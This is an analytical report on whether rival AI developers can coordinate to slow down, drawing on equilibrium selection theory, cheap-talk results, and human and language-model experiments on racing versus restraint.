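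Two people with a common prior can't hold different estimates of a risk once those estimates are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence (Aumann 1976). So if one chief executive puts the risk at 20%, another puts it at 5%, and neither changes their mind after these estimates become common knowledge, then either they have different priors or the numbers they give in public aren't the ones they believe.

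An equilibrium can exist even if the developers never agree about the risk. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that many games have one even when the players' beliefs are mutually inconsistent. The main condition is that there is a single probability distribution that treats the players' private information as independent and gives some probability to everything any player considers possible. Even when an equilibrium exists, though, the developers may have no way to find it.

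### Where the expectations come from

Developers can meet all of Theorem A's conditions whether they are certain of each other's restraint or certain that they will all race. The theorem takes these conjectures as given and doesn't explain how developers form them. Aumann and Brandenburger say they are describing what players do and believe, not why they do it or what they should do.

Aumann and Brandenburger give one example of how a player might know what another expects. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are. She therefore knows what he expects of her, though he may not realize that she does. Aumann and Brandenburger say they don't want to make too much of this story. It works because many people have bought cars before her. Leading AI companies have rarely had to decide whether to slow down together,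 so they have no comparable statistics.

Developers may not be able to reach the right expectations about each other by reasoning alone. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) asked whether players who don't start with a common prior could arrive at one before playing. He proved that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct can contradict each other. The two are always compatible in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but this doesn't cover the developers' game, because both developers gain from joint restraint.

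Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that equilibrium behavior "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone", and suggest that theories of learning may better justify Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions history, evolution and culture as other possible sources of correct beliefs, particularly in coordination games. Two developers that had kept earlier agreements with each other would have some reason to expect restraint, rather than the race they might expect if they had only ever competed.

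## Which equilibrium do players reach when there are several?

A contract to restrain singles out one outcome and penalizes departures from it. In the two-developer game, restraint and racing are both equilibria, since each developer will restrain if the other does and race if the other races. The fact that restraint is an equilibrium therefore doesn't single it out as a contract would. Two developers could agree on a slower pace, lose confidence in each other and both race, even though each would have kept the agreement if the other had.

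### How sure does a developer have to be?

Let p be the probability that A gives to B restraining. If A restrains, it gets 9 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 9p. If A races, it gets 8 with probability p and 7 otherwise. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when

9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 7/8. A needs to be at least 87.5% sure that B will restrain, even though joint restraint is the best outcome in the table for both of them.

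The threshold is this high because one of A's two possible mistakes is much worse for it than the other. A gets 1 less than it could have if it races when B restrains, but 7 less if it restrains when B races. Restraint therefore makes sense for A only if B is at least seven times as likely to restrain as to race.

Suppose that six developers make an agreement that works only if all of them keep it. A developer that restrains gets 9 if the other five do too, and 0 otherwise. A developer that races gets 8 if the other five all restrain, and 7 otherwise. The 7/8 threshold from before now applies to the chance that all five rivals restrain. If the developer thinks its rivals choose independently and gives each the same probability p of restraining, that chance is p⁵, so p must be at least the fifth root of 7/8, or about 97.4%. A developer that put p at 95% would see only a 77% chance of all five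 restraining. It would race, because racing would average 7.8 and restraint 7.0.

A developer needs less trust in each rival if it expects their choices to be correlated. In the extreme case, where the rivals will either all restrain or all race, 87.5% confidence that they will restrain is again enough. A developer also needs less trust if the agreement can survive a breach. If restraint still paid 9 and racing still paid 8 when one of the five rivals raced, a developer would need to be only about 87% confident in each rival's restraint.

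### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to find a procedure that picks one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure and not on the players' history. Two of the theory's criteria pick different equilibria in the two-developer game. Van Damme reviews the theory in detail.

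An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Joint restraint is payoff-dominant because it gives each developer 9 instead of 7.

Risk dominance compares how much each player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A developer loses 1 by leaving joint restraint and 7 by leaving joint racing. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for restraint and 7 × 7 = 49 for racing. Joint racing is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

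A symmetric game like this one allows a quicker test. If a developer has no idea what its rival will do and treats the rival's two actions as equally likely, restraint has an average payoff of 4.5 and racing has one of 7.5, so the developer races. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe risk dominance in roughly this way, as the best response to a uniform belief.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from a short list of axioms, one of which requires that two games with the same best replies have the same solution. For example, subtracting 3 from each developer's payoff whenever its rival restrains lowers the payoff from joint restraint to 6 and from racing alone to 5, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The best replies and the 7/8 threshold stay the same, but joint racing, which still pays 7, is now the better equilibrium for both. The subtraction does not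 affect risk dominance, which depends only on what a player should do given its beliefs. It does affect payoff dominance, because that depends on how much each player benefits from the other's choice, which the player does not control.

When the two criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments compelling, and says they acknowledged this weakness in their book's postscript. They concluded there that players will choose the better equilibrium only if doing so is part of their idea of rationality from the beginning. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that didn't compare payoffs between equilibria.

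Schelling was more hopeful about the game with two generals described earlier. He thought peace was the most plausible outcome if the generals were rational, made no mistakes and had no doubts about each other's payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that not all game theorists agree. War is the risk-dominant equilibrium here, since a general who switches alone loses 1 if both had chosen peace and 2 if both had chosen war. Schelling also thought that slight nervousness could destroy the peace. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other fears him.

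In models of learning, players also tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme explains that if members of a large population adjust to what has worked and occasionally experiment, this equilibrium may be the only one to survive in the long run. More starting points lead to it than to the alternatives, and it takes more experimenters to upset it. These models are weaker evidence about a few companies that rarely face the decision.

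Policies can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the two-developer game, restraint would become risk-dominant if the fine for racing exceeded 3, less than half the fine needed to rule out racing altogether. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding fine is 4. Protecting a developer whose rival breaks the agreement could also make restraint risk-dominant. This would happen if a lone restrainer got more than 6 instead of 0, because it would then lose less than 1 by restraining while its rival raced.

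### Focal points

Schelling also looked beyond the payoffs to explain how players choose an equilibrium. If two players win a prize only by naming the same positive whole number, most people choose 1, because it stands out as the smallest. Game theorists call an equilibrium that stands out a focal point. Schelling found that people could often coordinate this way, even in unfamiliar games with many equilibria. He didn't think we could work out what would stand out by formal analysis, any more than we could use it to prove "that a particular joke is bound to be funny".

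Either equilibrium of the two-developer game could be focal. Joint restraint stands out because it is best for both developers, and joint racing because they are used to it. Focal points may help more with settling the terms of an agreement than with choosing between these equilibria. Developers could slow down by any amount, but each probably finds it easier to expect the other to halt completely or slow down by a round number than by some other amount.

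### How small private doubts can select an equilibrium

So far both developers have known the payoffs exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied what they call global games, in which chance picks the true payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes them with its own slight error. They proved that with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero.

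Van Damme's handbook chapter works through an example, given here with the developers' actions. The value of racing, x, is uncertain.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **A races** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

Whatever the rival does, restraint is better if x is below 0 and racing is better if x is above 3. In between, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. At first the developers think x is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 4. Each then gets a private estimate very close to the true value.

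1. A developer whose estimate is clearly above 3 races, because it knows that racing is better whatever its rival does.
2. Consider a developer whose estimate is right at the edge of that region, at about 3. Its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least an even chance that the rival will race. Restraint is then worth at most 4 × ½ = 2, while racing is worth about 3½ if the rival is equally likely to do either. The developer races.
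3. The same reasoning applies to estimates slightly below 3, so the edge of the racing region moves down. A developer at the new edge again sees at least an even chance that its rival will race.
4. This continues as long as racing is better against an even chance of either action. Restraint is then worth 2 and racing is worth x + ½, so the edge stops at x = 1½.
5. Starting from estimates below 0, where restraint is always better, the same steps push the edge of the restraint region up to 1½.

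Each developer therefore restrains if its estimate is below 1½ and races if it is above. The risk-dominant equilibrium also switches from joint restraint to joint racing at 1½. A developer loses 3 − x if it alone deviates from joint restraint and x if it alone deviates from joint racing, and these losses are equal at 1½.

At x = 2, the table is the same as in the generals' game. The players go to war even when both are almost certain that peace would give them 4 each and war only 2. Suppose that estimates are never off by more than 0.1, and that A's estimate is 2. A knows that B's estimate could be as high as 2.2. If it were, B would think that A's could be 2.4, and that A might then think B's was 2.6. After six such steps, the estimates reach the region where racing is certain. In the previous section's example, B raced because it saw a one-in-five chance that A rated the risk much lower.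 Here the doubts can be as small as we like and still lead to racing, because they build up through what each developer thinks the other thinks.

### What the result assumes

The part of the argument that leads to racing works only if the developers think it possible, however unlikely, that racing is better whatever the rival does. AI developers can hardly rule this out, since they may not even know whether they are in the two-developer game or a prisoner's dilemma. The part that leads to restraint works only if they also think it possible that restraint is better whatever the rival does. Developers must also follow the reasoning through every step and expect their rivals to do the same.

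Most importantly, the payoffs can't be common knowledge. Suppose an institute both developers trusted measured x exactly and publicly announced that it was 2. Each would know that the other had heard the same number and had no reason to worry about values near 3. The chain of reasoning would not start, and both equilibria would be possible again. But publicity doesn't always help restraint. If x were 1, private doubts would have led both developers to choose restraint, and announcing that value would make joint racing possible again. A vague announcement would change less, because each developer would still rely mainly on its own estimate.

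Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a large class of games with more than two players or actions still has a unique outcome as the errors vanish, provided that each player's incentive to choose a higher action rises when others choose higher actions. But which outcome it is may depend on how the errors are distributed.

Van Damme gives the results for a game in which cooperation works only if everyone takes part, as in the six-developer agreement. When a developer's estimate leaves it undecided, that estimate is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, so there is a one-in-six chance that all five rivals have estimates that lead them to restrain. With small private doubts, developers therefore restrain only if each would be willing to do so given a one-in-six chance that all the others will. With our payoffs, each developer needs a seven-in-eight chance.

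Harsanyi and Selten's own method for larger games gives a cutoff of about 24.5% instead of 16.7%. It assumes that each developer starts out believing the others will either all restrain or all race, and that every probability it might assign to their all restraining is equally likely. A developer restrains only if that probability exceeds 7/8, so the others give it a 1/8 chance of restraining. The chance that five developers all restrain is then 1 in 32,768. The two methods can disagree about an agreement with more favorable payoffs, but both select racing here by a wide margin.

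### Coordination in the laboratory

Groups in the best-known experiments on this problem had much better odds than our six developers have. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes experiments in which 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

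If all players choose the same number, that is a strict equilibrium, whichever of the seven numbers it is, and equilibria with higher numbers are better for everyone. The groups played ten rounds and learned only their own earnings after each. They quickly fell to the worst of the seven equilibria and stayed there. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a review of this research, lists several later experiments with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14 that had the same result.

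If 1 and 7 had been the only choices, choosing 7 would have made sense for a participant who saw at least an even chance that everyone else would too. In a group of 14 to 16, that means being about 95% confident in each of the others. Six developers would need more confidence than this, both in the group and in each member.

In four of the six sessions, the experimenters then removed the penalty for choosing a number above the minimum. The groups soon all chose 7. When the penalty returned for five more rounds, they went back to choosing the lowest number despite their recent success. Developers that had cooperated when there was no penalty for it might therefore learn little about how their rivals would behave when there was one.

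*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) points out that the participants knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about what the others would choose. Groups can therefore fail to coordinate even without the uncertainty about payoffs that global games depend on. An earlier paper, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), concluded that the usual refinements of equilibrium don't explain the results, and proposed an account in which players adapt over time.

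History mattered more in another experiment, reported in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991). Groups of nine again chose numbers from 1 to 7, but their earnings depended on the group's median, so one cautious person couldn't lower everyone's earnings. The median in the first round set a precedent that the groups had trouble moving away from, and they reached neither the best equilibrium nor the safest one.

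Coordination can also fail in simple stag hunts. Devetag and Ortmann describe one that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran in 1992. One action always gave a player 800 points. The other gave 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise, so it had the higher expected score only if a player was more than 80% sure that the other would choose it too. Participants changed partners between rounds, and coordination failure was widespread when they could not communicate. Allowing messages between players made a large difference, which the next section discusses.

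Camerer's 2003 book on behavioral game theory listed the finding that "coordination failure is common" among the field's basic conclusions. Devetag and Ortmann disagree. They conclude that failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because fairly small changes in the design often prevented it:

- In the 1990 experiment, pairs who kept the same partner reached the best equilibrium, while pairs who changed partners didn't.
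- Groups did better when the best equilibrium paid much more than the worst.
- They also did better when choosing a high number cost less.
- Playing more rounds for smaller stakes in each made it cheaper to try a higher number, and it improved coordination, though not all groups reached the top.
- With 101 possible choices instead of 7, and twice as many rounds, groups tended to creep upward.

AI developers have some of these advantages. Only a few are at the frontier, they face the same rivals year after year, and they can slow down in small steps. But if misplaced trust hurts a developer as much as it does in the two-developer game, they lack the advantage that may matter most, which is having little to lose by trying to cooperate.

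### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race directly by recruiting people online and pairing them as companies in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development (restraint) and unsafe development (racing). A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

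From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

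Consider a simplified version in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average total earnings for one player:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At any maximum risk between 51.5% and 92.1%, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria, so the 60% and 90% groups faced the same kind of choice as in the two-developer game. A player in the 60% group should choose safe only if at least 68% sure that the other player will, while in the 90% group a 3% chance is enough. Risk dominance therefore selects unsafe at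 60% and safe at 90%.

The participants didn't behave this way. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that the higher risk would make people safer, but they found no significant difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict how often they chose unsafe either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It chose unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference that is significant in simple comparisons but not in their main regressions.

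When they explored other possible explanations for the choices, the clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. We would expect this from players who restrain themselves if the other does, though it doesn't prove that one player's move caused the next.

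The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take more risks. In one of the two fullest regressions, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe if both players had chosen safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). The other regression, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, has a similar estimate that isn't significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead reverses. These tests were exploratory, so it would take another experiment to establish the effect.

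The simplified version also leaves out a strategy that defeats unconditional restraint. A player can choose unsafe first and then copy the rival's last move. Against someone who is always safe, this player stays half a step ahead and wins the prize with little risk. Once such strategies are available, always being safe isn't an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, the only symmetric equilibrium in the paper's four-strategy model is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. A developer that promised restraint whatever its rivals did could similarly tempt a rival into a small breach.

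### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the 56% rate among human players, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

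Pham and colleagues also give the percentage of unsafe choices at each risk level for five of the models. The percentages here are rounded to whole numbers, and the human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Humans | 64 | 56 | 56 |
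| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The Gemini models chose safe more often as the risk rose, but the humans didn't do so between 60% and 90%. The two OpenAI models showed no steady response to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It chose unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it rarely did so at 60%. If so, it reached the only equilibrium of the simplified game at 10%, and the payoff-dominant one at both higher risks. Playing a copy of itself may have helped, since the two players were likely to reason alike.

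Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe about as often as people did, but behaved differently from move to move. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a person would do next, but a weak predictor of what the model would do. People's sequences of moves also varied more. When the researchers grouped similar sequences, they found eleven common patterns. People used all of them, while GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe ones in 95% of its games.

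Pham and colleagues ran larger races with the two OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew, though the rising need for trust might suggest it would. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of group size.

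It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues also varied the instructions for five of the seven models. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised their rates of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

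## Does announcing or signing the agreement make it credible?

Suppose that before choosing whether to restrain or race, A and B both sign a statement promising to restrain. No court will enforce it, and signing doesn't change either developer's payoffs. Economists call messages like this cheap talk. In the two-developer game, A should restrain only if it is at least 87.5% sure that B will, so B's signature is useful to A only if it makes A more confident that B will restrain. Aumann argued in 1990 that the signature should not make A more confident.

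### A racer would sign too

B wants A to restrain whether B itself plans to restrain or race. If B restrains, it gets 9 when A restrains and 0 when A races. If B races, it gets 8 when A restrains and 7 when A races. B therefore gains if its signature makes A more likely to restrain, and it loses nothing if A ignores the signature, so it signs in both cases. A can conclude only that B wants A to restrain, which A already knew from the payoffs.

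In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann concluded that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do" and that we can't consider it self-enforcing. Van Damme calls an agreement self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate from the recommended outcome. Aumann used the term more strictly, requiring the agreement itself to create the expectation that everyone would comply.

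His argument also lies behind Harsanyi's 1995 theory. Charness quotes Harsanyi as writing that it had convinced him to give up payoff dominance.

### Two properties of a promise

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties that help make a promise believable. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it when they expect the listener to believe it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

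They give the example of two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together at any of three equally good restaurants. When Susan says she is going to the second one, her message has both properties. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she wants to go there, and if she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint has neither property. The speaker would rather race even if the listener believed the promise, and would want the listener to believe it even when planning to race.

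In the two-developer game, B's promise is self-committing but not self-signaling. If B thinks A believes the promise, B expects A to restrain, and B then prefers keeping the promise (a payoff of 9) to breaking it (8). But B would want A to believe the promise even if B planned to break it. Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong, yet suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring players to the better equilibrium. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Players don't have to do this in equilibrium, because it is always an equilibrium for listeners to ignore every message and for speakers, knowing this, to say anything.

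Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. According to Charness, Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but thought the situation "rather unclear" if the player speaks before deciding what to do.

Suppose B signs before deciding whether to restrain or race, and thinks there is a probability q that A will believe its promise and restrain. B keeps the promise only if q is at least 7/8. If q is lower, B races, but it still signs because signing may persuade A to restrain. A developer's promise can therefore be sincere and hold, but only if the developer is already fairly sure that its rival will believe it.

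### Changing one payoff

Suppose that a developer racing alone gets 6 instead of 8, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 7, 7 |

If B plans to race, it now gets 7 when A races too and only 6 when A restrains, so it has no reason to trick A into restraining. If B plans to restrain, it still wants A to believe that it will. Only a developer that means to keep the promise gains by making it, so A has good reason to believe the promise.

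This change also lowers the confidence that each developer needs from 87.5% to 70%, which would make restraint easier even without any talk. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, separate the two effects. Their example is about firms deciding whether to invest, but it applies equally well to our developers. B would restrain if it were sure enough that A would too. There is a 4/5 chance that A is willing to do the same and a 1/5 chance that A will race whatever B does. Only A knows which is true.

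| A's payoff | Both restrain | Only A restrains | Only B restrains | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Willing A** | 10 + x | −90 | x | 0 |
| **Determined A** | −10 + x | −110 | x | 0 |

B's payoffs have the same pattern as a willing A's. A developer gains or loses x when its rival shows restraint, whatever the developer itself does, so x doesn't affect either one's best reply. B gains 10 by joining A in restraint and loses 90 by restraining alone. It therefore needs to be at least 90% sure that A will show restraint, but it can't be more than 80% sure. Without communication, both developers race.

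If A makes an announcement first, whether it can lead to restraint depends on x. If x is −1, a determined A prefers that B race, because it gets 0 if B races and −1 if B restrains. It has no reason to pretend to be willing, so there is an equilibrium in which A tells the truth and both developers restrain whenever A is willing. If x is 1, a determined A prefers that B restrain, so it would make the same promise as a willing A. B therefore learns nothing from the promise, and both developers race in every equilibrium. Raising x from −1 to 1 increases the value of joint restraint to each willing developer from 9 to 11, but makes it impossible to arrange by talking.

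Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this for a listener with two possible actions. If every type of speaker wants the listener to take the same action, every type will send a message that makes that action as likely as possible. So no message that a speaker actually sends can affect what the listener does.

The same problem arises in the earlier example, where B suspected that A put the risk of disaster at only 5%. Even if A did hold that estimate, it would still want B to show restraint, so it would announce an estimate of 20%, and B would have no reason to believe the announcement.

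The proof assumes that only one side talks. Baliga and Morris also constructed an example in which both sides talk and their messages carry some information, even though everyone wants their rival to restrain. Applied to AI developers, each developer has a 1/2 chance of being eager to restrain, a 1/3 chance of being hesitant and a 1/6 chance of being determined to race. Hesitant developers send one message and the others send another. When two hesitant developers meet, they learn from the messages that both are hesitant, and both restrain. A determined racer doesn't imitate them, because the hesitant message would give it only a 1/3 chance of facing a rival that restrains, while the other message gives it a 1/2 chance. The example shows that two-way talk can sometimes overcome Aumann's problem, but the result depends on carefully chosen proportions.

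### Would a racing developer want its rivals to race?

A promise between AI developers would be self-signaling if a developer that planned to race preferred its rivals to race too. Usually it would prefer them to hold back, because that leaves it more customers and a longer lead. If racing is dangerous, a rival's restraint also makes the racer safer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, a player who always made the unsafe choice would earn more against a safe rival than against an unsafe one at all three risk levels.

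A developer could have the opposite preference for a few reasons. Regulators, customers and employees might punish a company that broke a pact alone, but have trouble blaming any one company if they all broke it. In the original two-developer game, a penalty above 1 that fell only on a lone racer would make the promise self-signaling. A developer might also rely on research its rivals publish, or its leaders might want the technology to advance quickly whoever builds it. Such a company would have less reason to conceal its plans.

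Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar problem, in which one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm profits when the other cuts its output, so a firm that means to cheat would make the same offer. They note that the offer would be self-signaling if retaliation left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. Antitrust law nevertheless disapproves of such talk, and there would be little reason to object to it if it never worked. Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support the law.

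### Promises in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these ideas, mostly with stag hunt games. Participants saw neutral labels for the two actions, but in this report the cautious action is called racing and the other is called restraint.

The previous section described a stag hunt from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992). In the last 11 of its 22 rounds, according to Charness, both players restrained 0% of the time without messages, 53% of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 90% of the time when both could. But a racer got 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to race had nothing to gain from misleading the other, and the game doesn't test Aumann's argument.

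In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) varied the payoffs in a game to test whether announcing an agreement makes it credible. In their main experiment, 160 people at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different person. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, then chose freely. Players always earned 1,000 points each if both showed restraint, and a player who showed restraint alone got nothing.

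| Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Times both promised restraint | Times both then restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 148 | 137 (93%) |
| 900 | 700 | 130 | 32 (25%) |
| 700 | 900 | 25 | 18 (72%) |

The first row repeats the payoffs of Cooper and colleagues, and the second has Aumann's structure. People promised restraint about equally often in these two games, 86% and 81% of the time, but they kept the promise much less often in the second. Being able to talk raised the share of all pairings in which both players restrained from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second.

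Part of the difference could come from the second game's extra risk, because restraint requires 87.5% confidence there and 80% in the first game. But people behaved almost identically in the two games when they couldn't send messages, which suggests that this risk wasn't the main reason they broke their promises.

Clark and colleagues ran the third game in two additional sessions. In this game, a racer wants the other player to race too, so the promise to restrain is self-signaling. People mostly kept their agreements, but fewer than half of their announcements were promises to restrain, and they usually settled on racing together. Joint restraint was worth only 100 points more than joint racing, a gain that may not have seemed worth the risk. Even when people can believe each other's announcements, they may use them to coordinate on the worse equilibrium.

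### When talk worked anyway

Charness got a much more hopeful result with 252 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intention on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. He used three sets of payoffs, including the two-developer game with every number multiplied by ten. In that version, both players chose restraint 86% of the time, compared with 17% when nobody could send a message. The confidence needed for restraint ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths across the three versions, but the results with messages did not noticeably differ.

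In the two-developer game, senders usually expected receivers to trust them, which made keeping a promise worthwhile. Writing the promise down was not enough by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised restraint 79% of the time but kept only 7 of their 71 promises, and receivers rarely believed them.

Charness also tested Farrell's idea about timing, with payoffs close to those of the two-developer game. Senders first recorded their choice and then wrote the message, and receivers knew this. Both players now chose restraint only 38% of the time, though some groups cooperated almost throughout while others fell into racing. By the most cautious statistical test, these results differed significantly from those of the sessions in which messages came first, but not from those of the sessions without messages.

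In these sessions, senders who had already chosen restraint said so in 84 of 85 cases, and those who had already chosen to race claimed restraint in 63 of 95. Because a third of the racers were honest, the messages were slightly more informative than Aumann argued. A claim of restraint raised the probability that the sender had chosen it from 47% to 57%, but receivers needed about 86% for restraint to be their better choice.

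It is less clear why the people in Manchester broke so many promises. When Charness used the second Manchester game's payoffs in Barcelona, both players chose restraint 84% of the time, compared with 18.5% in Manchester, so the payoffs alone can't explain the gap. In Barcelona only one player sent a message, written by hand, while in Manchester both players typed messages at the same time. The participants may also have had different expectations of each other. Two developers signing a pact are closer to the Manchester players because both make a promise, but they would have far more opportunity to discuss it.

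Later research hasn't settled the matter. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, surveys experiments up to 2024 and finds that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts where both players have the same payoffs. Two-way messages can also work, but their effects vary more across studies. Messages are much less effective when only one player would gain from the better equilibrium. That could matter if one AI developer is well ahead and a slowdown mainly gives its rivals time to catch up.

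Communication may help players coordinate even when messages cost money. In the stag hunt games in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016), people sent far fewer messages when they had to pay a small amount for each one, but they could still reach the better equilibrium about as often as people who could send them for free.

### Track records and larger groups

A developer might learn more from what its rival did last time than from what its rival announces. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared announcements with past actions in games played over ten rounds with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced an intention. In others, one player saw what the other had done in the previous round against someone else.

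In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt experiment, the two players chose the same action 51% of the time without any information, 84% with announcements and 67% when one could see the other's past action. Aumann's problem didn't arise in this game because a racer's payoff was the same whatever the rival did, so a player planning to race gained nothing by announcing restraint. It did arise in their prisoner's dilemma, where people restrained 22% of the time without information and 40% with either announcements or past actions, although Duffy and Feltovich had expected past actions to work better.

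The rise in restraint is surprising, since a promise in a prisoner's dilemma gives neither player a selfish reason to show restraint. Farrell and Rabin suggest that people playing for moderate sums often behave as if they want to cooperate when the other person does. If so, their payoffs included more than the money in the table, and they were playing a stag hunt. Charness's students broke nine promises out of ten, so they evidently weren't playing a stag hunt.

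In larger groups, a promise has to persuade several people at once. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, gave groups of nine the payoffs from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiments, in which people chose numbers from 1 to 7 and mostly failed to reach the best equilibrium. Before choosing, everyone now sent a message suggesting the number they planned to pick, and the group saw how many people had sent each number. Communication helped groups coordinate on the best equilibrium, whether earnings depended on the lowest number chosen or the median. People's choices often matched their messages, but the messages within a group weren't always unanimous. Blume and Ortmann think this may be because the high numbers were risky and the messages weren't self-signaling.

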